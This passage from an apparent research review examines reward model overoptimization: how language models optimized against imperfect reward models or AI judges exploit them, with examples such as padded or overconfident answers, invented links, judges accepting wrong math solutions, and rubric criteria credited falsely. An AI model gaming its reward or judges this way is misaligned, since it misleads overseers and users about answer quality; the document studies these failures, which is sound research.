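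The proxy has to be cautious, meaning that it lowers the scores of answers the data cover poorly, because good estimates on average aren't enough. A kind of answer with few comparisons can get a high score by luck, and optimization then picks it. Zhu and colleagues proved that the ordinary fitted proxy can fail in cases where a cautious one succeeds. In their examples, the ordinary proxy's expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons there are. So coverage error can lead to a poor outcome even when the reward model can represent the label target exactly.

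Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes. They learn features that many answers share, but they aren't given a short, complete list of those features. The independent-reward ceiling therefore helps explain slow growth, but it is a poor guide to what a large pretrained reward model can achieve with a given dataset.

The law also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped that restriction in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their system updated a 9-billion-parameter language model and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generated 16 answers, scored them with 100 small networks attached to the reward model, and requested a label for the pair on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched standard training on 200,000.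 The team extrapolated that a million labels chosen this way would match standard training on a billion, but did not test this.

Fewer comparisons can also suffice when rewards are independent. If all answers are relevant and the labels contain no mistakes, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 775 answers by comparing every pair, or to find the best of 300,001 answers in a knockout tournament. Choosing pairs based on earlier results can bring a developer closer to the ceiling, but not above it, because an answer's reward is still unknown when it first enters a comparison. Asghari and colleagues used one simulator, built on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro model, to both provide the labels and judge the results. Like the gold-model experiments, their experiment measures how efficiently a system learns the simulator's preferences.

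### What random mistakes do

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They drew each label at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the gold rewards, so mistakes were most common when two answers had nearly equal rewards. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% were wrong. The square-root curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, compared with about 99% without noise. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm now fitted very slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

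The theorem predicts that noise leaves the form of the law unchanged. In the noisy version of the proof, each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the number of comparisons per answer grows, these shares settle, and the highest-scoring answer gets closer to the truly best one. The ceiling stays the same, but reaching it takes more data, and the proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how much more. If the noise scale equals the spread of rewards, the proof's bound on the loss at 300,000 comparisons is tens of thousands of standard deviations. The evidence that the law holds under noise at realistic sizes therefore comes from the experiment.

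Suppose labellers reverse a share q of their votes at random. A true vote share of s then appears as q + (1 − 2q)s. As long as q is below one half, the majority still favours the same answer, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2q. When the true shares are close to even, estimating the true lead with the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many votes, or four times as many for q = 0.25.

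Coste and colleagues used this kind of noise in 2023, reversing 25% of the gold model's labels regardless of how far apart the answers were. Even a pair with an obvious winner had a 75% chance of a correct label, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.1 units. The two experiments therefore simulate different labellers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that mistakes in real preference data cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Bradley-Terry labels partly reproduce this pattern, because they are wrong more often on close pairs, but neither experiment makes some prompts harder to judge for reasons other than the reward gap.

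Coste and colleagues trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on labels for 46,000 prompts. Larger proxies and more data helped, as in the 2022 experiments. Reversing some labels at random worsened overoptimization, even though the reversals favoured no particular kind of answer. Random mistakes cause this harm through estimation error. In a finite dataset, they leave chance patterns that a reward model can learn, and best-of-n then searches thousands of answers for ones that score highly because of those patterns.

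### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If the harmful errors result partly from chance, reward models trained with different random seeds should make different errors. Coste and colleagues therefore combined the scores of five proxies that differed only in their seeds, using either the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four proxies score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score a second answer 1.5. The average ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.5. The lowest score ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1, and so does the average minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0.

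Under best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, but simple averaging did when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken proxy can still pull up the average. The cautious methods also performed well when the researchers reversed 35% of the labels.

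Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious ensembles reduced it but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of the gain.

Larger proxies still benefited from ensembles. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the ensemble's penalized average scored higher under the gold model than single proxies on 61% of prompts at 7 million parameters and 74% at 1.3 billion. Increasing size had evidently not removed the errors that vary with the seed, possibly because the larger proxies memorized more of the reversed labels during their five passes through the data.

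Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between ensemble members. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, optimizing its average score gives the same result as optimizing the average of all the reward models that the training procedure could produce. The gap between the two results shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members. The ensemble therefore approaches the best possible result if that overall average equals the gold reward, but it keeps any error the overall average contains. The five proxies in the 2023 experiment shared the same reversed labels, so a chance pattern strong enough to mislead all of them would survive any number of seeds, though fresh labels could remove it.

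Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models trained on human votes. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Ensemble members could then differ in pretraining as well as later training, which made them more diverse. On a summarization task, optimizing for the average score of five separately pretrained reward models produced summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, as scored by a larger T5 reward model, compared with 87% when the members shared their pretraining and 85% for a typical single reward model.

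But even the more diverse ensembles shared faults. Optimizing for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Optimizing for helpfulness raised the share of answers in list form to about half, from about 8% in the human data. Lists were equally common among the answers that labellers preferred and those they rejected, so a simple bias towards lists in their votes doesn't explain the increase. The ensemble members probably made the same mistake when extrapolating to answers unlike their training data, which would be shared coverage error. In the summarization data, labellers did prefer slightly longer summaries, and optimization pushed that preference far beyond anything they had seen.

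Agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that a score is right. Random label mistakes tend to make the members disagree. In the 2023 experiment, the variance between proxies started much higher with noisy labels than without. But a bias that runs through all the labels teaches every member the same error, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't correct it.

### Why the noise results don't extend to bias

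In all the experiments with artificial noise, the mistakes were independent and the labels still favoured the gold model's choice on average, so more votes on any pair would have revealed which answer the gold model preferred. Human mistakes need not behave this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that when working conditions affect many labellers at once, their errors become correlated, and the labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels would. By the usual formula for the precision of an average, 300,000 votes whose errors all have a correlation of 0.01 are worth about 100 independent votes. If the shared error also persists in one direction, it becomes part of the target that the labels define.

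Such a bias would not change the shape of the law for data size. In the earlier worked example, the intended reward had variance 1, the label target had variance 1.25, and four fifths of any gain on the label target was a gain in intended reward. Aouad and colleagues' theorem applies to the label target, so the gain in intended reward follows the same curve in M at 80% of the height.

The bias lowers the maximum intended gain by about 11% compared with unbiased labels, whether there are 600 comparisons or 300,000, so collecting more data doesn't close the gap. An experiment that measures success by the label target would not reveal the problem, because the fit would be equally good.

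## Tests that use people or another AI as the judge

A gold model can't be used to find mistakes in its own labels, so some researchers have instead had people grade the optimized answers, or used an AI model that wasn't involved in the labelling. These judges can catch errors that a gold model misses, but they miss some errors too.

### New votes on optimized summaries

OpenAI measured overoptimization with human judges two years before the gold-model experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized several language models against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

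Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the models in this test had moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the models used in the study's main results.

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why the reward model was imperfect: limited capacity, few comparisons, and a narrow range of summaries in the data. These correspond to approximation, estimation and coverage error. Coverage error was probably large for the most heavily optimized models, because the optimized models that contributed summaries to the training data had moved at most 3.2 nats.

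The judges came from the same workforce as the original labellers, so their verdicts approximate the label target. A fall in their approval therefore reveals fit error of any kind, including errors that a gold model might share with the proxy. It doesn't reveal the labellers' consistent mistakes, because the judges make the same ones.

In a 2019 OpenAI project, labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the language model learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues report that the labellers rated the resulting summaries highly, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The project would have passed a test that used the same labellers as judges.

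The 2020 team responded by training labellers to apply the researchers' standard and checking throughout how often the two groups agreed. Labellers came to agree with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Some of the remaining disagreement was noise, because on pairs that several people had judged, taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Majority voting would not have removed the 2019 labellers' preference for copied text, because they shared it.

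The study provides less evidence about size. The team trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy on held-out votes by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for each doubling of the data. But the team didn't repeat the overoptimization test for each size. Summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter system beat those from a 1.3-billion-parameter one, but both the language model and the reward model were larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size.

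### Splitting the votes in half

New human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so Anthropic also tried a test that reuses old ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot answers in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized language models against a reward model from the first half, then scored the results with reward models from the second. The reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

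The two reward models gave similar scores until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model being optimized gave higher scores than the one trained on the other half of the data.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Their best evidence comes from two sets of runs with the same seven sizes of language model. Every language model trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set, and against a reward model of its own size in the other. The language models that trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

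This comparison separates the size of the reward model from that of the language model. But the judge matched the large reward model in size and pretraining, so the two may share errors. Larger reward models from the second half also separated the language models more sharply. This shows that they are better judges, but not necessarily that they are harder to exploit.

Simple algebra shows which errors this test can detect. Each reward model's score is the label target plus that model's fit error. When we subtract one score from the other, the label target cancels:

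score from first half − score from second half = fit error of first − fit error of second

The gap between the two reward models excludes label error of any size, because that error is part of the label target. It also excludes any fit error that the two models share. Reward models of the same size have similar approximation error, and neither half of the data contains many votes on unusual answers, so the gap mainly measures estimation error, along with any coverage error that differs between the halves. Bai and colleagues call the experiments "not conclusive", because the two reward models may fail in the same way.

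They also describe a bias that both halves of the data probably contained. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Suppose the crowdworkers' preference for an invented link is equivalent to one unit of reward. Both reward models then add about one unit for it. As the language model learns to invent links, both scores rise and the gap between them stays about the same. Individual crowdworkers' habits could also have entered both halves, since at one stage roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

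Such an error can be hard to trace, as another example shows. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two replies to a question about American elections. One admitted ignorance, and the other was polished but subtly wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong one. They may have learned this preference from raters who didn't check facts, which would be label bias. The researchers instead suggest a coverage error, because the training data contained only answers written by AI models.

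The split-half runs also capped answers at 32 tokens, or about 25 words. This left little room for the long, padded answers that overoptimization often produces.

In a separate test, crowdworkers compared versions of Anthropic's final chatbot from different points in its training. The chatbot improved much less than its reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used for the reward model's predictions. The rest is consistent with overoptimization. This test followed one training process, so it doesn't show whether a smaller reward model would have done worse.

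### GPT-4 as the judge of directly trained models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the separate reward model, but the language model they train still contains an implicit one. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

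Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on the Reddit summaries, using open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. Instead of the gold reward, they used the win rate, which is the share of each model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

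The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the formula from the 2022 reinforcement learning runs fitted the curves well. At a given β, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized much less, and hardly at all under one of the three methods. When β was low, models often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

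Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on length. The length of a summary explained clearly more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features and extrapolates from them. Length was not the only cause of overoptimization, though, because a 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized when the training objective included a correction for length.

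Coverage error takes an extreme form in these methods. Suppose voters compare only answers A and B and split evenly, and the starting model gives both the same probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for a model that gives each 50% and for one that gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all its probability on an answer C that nobody compared. The outcome depends on how the model generalizes. A larger model may generalize better, but the votes don't ensure it.

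GPT-4 didn't supply the labels, so its judgments can differ from those of the people who did. If labellers overrated some kind of summary and GPT-4 did not, the win rate could fall even for a model that had learned the labels perfectly. This makes the test sensitive to some label errors, but a falling win rate doesn't show whether fit error or label error is responsible. The test can't detect a bias that GPT-4 shares with the labellers, and GPT-4's own biases can distort the results. The size comparison is also ambiguous because the language model and its implicit reward model are the same network. The largest network had only 6.9 billion parameters.

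### Recent comparisons of small and large judges

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's language models, compares reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same language model. The largest reward model gave the best style-corrected result on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. Answer length also stayed steadier with the largest reward model, while the language model trained against the smallest raised its reward by writing longer answers. The correction covers only the style features its designers chose, so the AI judge's other preferences could still affect the ranking.

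*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also found that larger reward models helped when training language models to write stories. These reward models wrote a verdict on a pair of stories instead of giving each a score. For a 4-billion-parameter language model, increasing the reward model from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak Elo rating from 1488 to 1719. That 231-point difference corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons between the two. So the gains continued after the reward model became larger than the language model.

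The results were less regular for reward models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter version led to a peak rating of 1507, and the 14-billion-parameter version to 1451. This reversal may be due to chance. The study gives no interval for it, but the intervals it gives for other differences in peak rating are all more than 130 points wide.

Accuracy was also a poor predictor of which reward model would train the better language model. The reasoning reward models predicted held-out labels better at every size, but they produced the better-rated language model in only one of eight matched settings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch and proposes a partial explanation. A language model learns little from a reward model that gives all of its answers nearly the same score, even if the ranking is accurate. The best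 reward model also depended on the starting language model.

Like the gold-model experiments, the story-writing experiment can't detect flaws that its judge misses, because the same 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, both labelled the comparisons and rated the results. In one highly rated case, 94% of the language model's stories opened with the same line. The judge saw only two competing stories at a time, so its ratings couldn't account for hundreds of others beginning the same way. Raychev and colleagues also tried a different judge on 80 pairs, but only to compare the reasoning and non-reasoning versions, not the sizes, and the result was inconclusive.

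Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used AI judges to train small language models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was their estimate of whether the solution was right. The judges had no training on comparisons, so the test measures their total error rather than fit error or label error. The table shows the results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family, with accuracy measured on new problems.

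| Language model | Judge | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
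| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

The largest judge avoided the loss of accuracy that the smallest one caused, but it produced no detectable improvement. In one solution that it accepted, every step was correct except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger language model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so some improvement was possible. For the smaller language model, even this perfect reward produced no detectable gain.

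Size mattered less between model families than within them. Late in the training of the smaller language model, a 7-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo family accepted 89% of wrong answers, slightly more than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. *HARVE* (2026) found a similar pattern without training any language model. It tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit common weaknesses. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model from another family on most kinds of alteration. Parameter count alone is therefore an unreliable way to choose a reward model. Extra parameters may not be the cause of the worse results, because reward models from different families also differ in their training data and methods.

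### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's mistakes from mistakes in the criteria it was given. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, an AI verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of criteria met, by weight. The rubric plays the role that the label target plays elsewhere, because even a perfect verifier would reward only what the rubric lists.

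The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies checked the verifiers' decisions. Of the criteria that the weak verifier newly credited on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The two verifiers differ in more than size, but the result fits the usual pattern that a better judge is harder to exploit but can still be exploited.

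The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The language model's score peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and then lost a quarter of its gain, while under the strong verifier it was still rising at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked strong AI judges to compare the language model before and after training with the better verifier. The judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that require an answer to include some piece of information. Those criteria were associated with longer answers that made more claims, and with lower ratings from judges without the rubric.

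## Whether size removes a reward model's taste for style

Long answers earned undeserved rewards in many of the experiments with human and AI judges. Length is easy to count, so researchers can compare how strongly the labels favour it with how strongly a reward model does. They can do the same for other features of style (how an answer is presented rather than what it claims). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

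### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and labelled the one with more net upvotes as preferred, which gave about 15 million comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once, then measured the loss on test sets from other sources.

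Some tests paired a good answer with one that looked good but had a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off topic. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models overrate polished but wrong answers partly because they were trained on too few comparisons.

Other tests paired right and wrong answers to questions on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, or checked whether an answer followed instructions. With training on the same votes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. Correctness in these tests is judged by reference answers or by running code, not by votes, so the gains are in intended reward.

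The remaining tests measured opinions, using visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena (a site for comparing anonymous chatbots), trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgements by GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose with more training. The smallest model did worse than the other two, but the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

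### Comparing the model's preference with the votes

To find out whether style explained the flat results, Wang and colleagues examined forum pairs that they had kept out of training. For each pair they recorded which answer was longer, which had won the vote and which the reward model scored higher. They measured the link between any two of these with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables. Take the statements "the first answer is longer" and "the first answer won". Then

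phi = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(T₁T₂T₃T₄)

where n₁₁ counts the pairs for which both statements are true, n₀₀ those for which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those for which only one is. The four totals T count how often each statement is true and how often it is false. If the order of the answers is random, phi is simply the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins minus the share in which it loses. If the longer answer wins 60% of the votes, phi is 0.2.

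The same calculation, applied to the reward model's choices instead of the votes, measures how closely the model follows length. Early in training, the model predicted the vote correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. If, for illustration, the longer answer won 60% of all votes, the model would have picked the longer answer in about 66% of pairs, giving a phi of 0.33, compared with 0.2 for the votes. As training continued, accuracy rose slowly on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others, so the model's phi moved down towards that of the votes.

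Larger models and more training data both lowered the correlation between the model's choices and style, while accuracy on the votes rose. The pattern held for length and, more weakly, for formatting such as headings and bold text. Wang and colleagues conclude that small or undertrained models rely on features that are easy to detect, much as Rafailov and colleagues found for small models trained without a separate reward model. All the models learned from the same votes, so they differ in fit error. Because the comparison uses the labels themselves rather than a gold model, it is unusually direct evidence that size reduces fit error in style.

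Wang and colleagues report that the votes' correlation with style was "consistently lower" than the models'. Taken at face value, this means that even the largest model overvalued style, but random mistakes in the votes also lower their correlation with style. Suppose the label target favours the longer answer in 75% of pairs, a phi of 0.5, and 30% of votes are randomly reversed. The recorded votes then have a phi of 0.2. A reward model that copied the label target perfectly would have a higher phi than the votes, 0.5, without overvaluing style.

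The excess over the votes is therefore an unreliable measure of the remaining fit error. The decline with size is better evidence, because noise in the votes is the same for every model. But a large model could still be above the recorded votes even if it already follows style less than the label target does. Only a model below the votes' level would clearly have learned a weaker preference for style than the votes contain.

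Voters may also have good reason to prefer longer answers. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between the length of a forum answer and its upvotes, and point out that long answers often reflect more effort. Some of the votes' phi may therefore reflect better answers rather than bias. Phi can show whether a reward model is getting closer to its labels, but not how much of the labels' preference for length is bias.

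### Why larger models did not predict opinions better

Wang and colleagues think the opinion tests themselves reward style. A reward model that stops overvaluing length will do worse on a test whose judges like long answers, even if it has become better at judging content. To check this, they modelled the test labels with a formula that includes style separately:

probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × score difference + β × style difference))

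The score difference comes from the reward model, and the style difference covers length, lists, headings and bold text. The researchers chose α and β to best fit the test labels. If the judges like long answers, β accounts for that, and the reward model's scores only have to explain the rest. Setting β to zero gives the result without style control.

Controlling for style made a large difference for the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements. The difference grew with model size and training data, as one would expect if larger models add less style preference of their own. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted opinions better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it remained slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's judgements.

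Style doesn't explain everything, however, because more training data still brought no improvement after style control. The team calls this an open question. On HelpSteer2, style control changed very little, yet the loss was flat there too. HelpSteer2's annotators followed written guidelines under strict quality control, so their idea of a good answer may differ from that of forum voters.

Another explanation is that people disagree. If some judges like brief answers and others like detailed ones, no single score can predict every judge's choice, so the loss can't fall below a certain level. The loss can also rise while the ranking stays the same. Suppose judges split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, and the reward model scores the majority's choice higher. If the gap between the two scores grows from one unit to two, the average loss rises from 0.71 to 0.93 because the model has become too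 confident.

This could explain some of the flat or rising curves, but not the effect of style control. In that analysis, the researchers refitted α with and without the style term, which corrects for overconfidence in both cases. Disagreement among judges also affects every reward model's test equally, so it doesn't explain why the larger model moves ahead once style is controlled. Both explanations are probably partly right.

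Wang and colleagues argue that apparent contradictions in forum votes are genuine preferences, not noise. They used an existing reward model to remove the votes it disagreed with, then trained new models on only the removed votes. These models chose the wrong answer on most tests. On one benchmark their accuracy was 16% to 20%, compared with about 85% for models trained on the remaining votes. But because every removed vote contradicts the existing reward model, a model trained on those votes learns to reverse that model's ranking whether they are noise or real opinions. The low accuracy is therefore not evidence of a consistent opposing preference.

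Some of the test labels are plainly wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, a user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The voter preferred an answer that claimed to prove it over one that gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. WorldPM scored the counterexample higher, which counted as an error. Since WorldPM hadn't trained on this vote, the example doesn't show that it can overcome errors in its training labels.

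The team also ran best-of-256 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, at a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats. The reward models chose shorter answers as they trained on more data, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

On ArenaHard, where the AI judge is told to value concise answers, the larger reward model did clearly better, and results kept improving until about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where the judge gets no such instruction, uncorrected scores mostly followed length, and the larger model peaked after 600,000 comparisons. More training therefore seems to help or hurt the same reward model depending on the judge.

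### Two sizes from one training pipeline

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Stanford researchers, tested five openly available reward models against correct answers instead of opinions. Two of the models came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, and differed mainly in their starting language model, Qwen3 with either 0.6 or 8 billion parameters.

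For length, the researchers used grade-school math problems. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, both about 180 words long, and then padded the correct one to about 480 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. For overconfidence, they compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they added a suggested answer to the user's question and counted only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion.

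| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct solution, concise version | 79% | 85% |
| Prefers the correct solution, padded version | 68% | 71% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 31 points | 23 points |
| Correlation between preferred confidence level and correctness | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Sides with a user who is wrong | 43% | 24% |
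| Sides with a user who is right | 84% | 96% |

The larger model was more accurate throughout, but padding reduced its accuracy about as much as the smaller model's, by 14 percentage points compared with 12. Both models penalized length, and extra parameters didn't reduce the penalty.

Hedging reduced the larger model's accuracy less than the smaller one's, but the larger model preferred confident wording nearly as strongly. When the researchers compared a plain and a hedged version of the same correct answer, both models almost always scored the plain version higher. Even on questions where caution was warranted because the reward model had ranked a wrong answer first, the smaller model preferred the plain version in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the larger one in 79% to nearly 100%. The larger model probably loses less accuracy because it is better at recognizing correct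 answers, so a hedge less often changes which answer it scores highest.

Sycophancy fell most clearly with size, but training mattered at least as much. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI sided with mistaken users 58% of the time, more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model. The audit doesn't show where this tendency came from. A reward model can become sycophantic because its labellers preferred agreement or because it generalized poorly from good labels.

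Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher rewards to the writing style of particular language models. They measured how typical an answer was of one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. Ignoring sign, the correlation averaged 0.12 for the smaller Skywork model and 0.09 for the larger. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest being for the smaller Skywork model.

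The audit compares scores with correctness, so it measures the total error. Because the two Skywork models share a training pipeline, the differences between them mostly reflect fit error, though two sizes can't establish a trend. The length penalty both models show could come from the labels or from a mistake both make on unfamiliar padded answers. Separating these causes would require an experiment that plants a known style bias in the labels.

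Another pair of related reward models improved little with size. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of a reward model called GRM. On pairs where the wrong answer had more elaborate formatting or more detail than the correct one, the smaller version chose correctly 49% of the time and the larger 51%. On a test of other superficial features, such as an assertive tone, both scored 70%.

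The same team built a test from 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had voted for the shorter answer even though the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. The 3-billion-parameter version agreed with the voters in 36% of pairs and the 8-billion-parameter version in 34%, while guessing would have scored 50%. But a test selected this way also includes pairs where people voted for the shorter answer by mistake. If people really preferred the longer answer in 80% of such comparisons and voted the wrong way 20% of the time, half of the votes for the shorter answer would be mistakes, and even a perfect reward model would score only 50%. The low scores therefore overstate the bias, but they are still no evidence that size reduced it.

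### Removing a preference without adding parameters

If a reward model favours a style because it is too small to judge anything subtler, the remedy is more parameters. Fein and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the model's size unchanged. They gave the model padded and concise versions of correct solutions and recorded its activations, the numbers from which its last layer computes the score. The difference between the average activations for the two versions gave a direction associated with length. They removed the component along that direction from the activations of every new answer before the last layer scored it.

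This method raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on padded solutions from 68% to 76%, above the unedited 8-billion-parameter model's 71%. The larger model improved to 81%. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed for either model. The same method almost eliminated the accuracy loss from hedging in both models. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong often also reduced agreement with users who were right.

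Liu and colleagues found something similar by changing only the weights of the last layer. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, their edits raised accuracy from 34% to 45% for the larger GRM model and from 20% to 56% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They made the edits without using the human preferences from the test.

These networks already held enough information to make better judgements, so a large part of their bias toward long and confident answers can't be approximation error. Training had given the wrong weight to features that the networks could represent. More parameters may still help indirectly, as they seem to have done in WorldPM, by making it easier to learn what separates a good long answer from a bad one.

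### Corrections that create new biases

The direction of a length bias can also change. The oldest reward model in the audit, a DeBERTa model from 2023, favored length. It chose the correct mathematics solution 50% of the time when that solution was concise and 84% when it was padded. All four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, with the largest drop, from 81% to 56%, in the Allen Institute's model. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to datasets that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers, and conclude that the correction went too far. The older and newer models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

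A reward model that penalizes padded mathematics answers may still reward long answers elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.47 for the smaller Skywork model and 0.30 for the larger. That test mixes answers to different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed. Among 64 answers to the same mathematics problem, the correlation was close to zero for both Skywork models. The direction of a length bias therefore depends partly on which answers one compares.

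Correcting one bias during reinforcement learning can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

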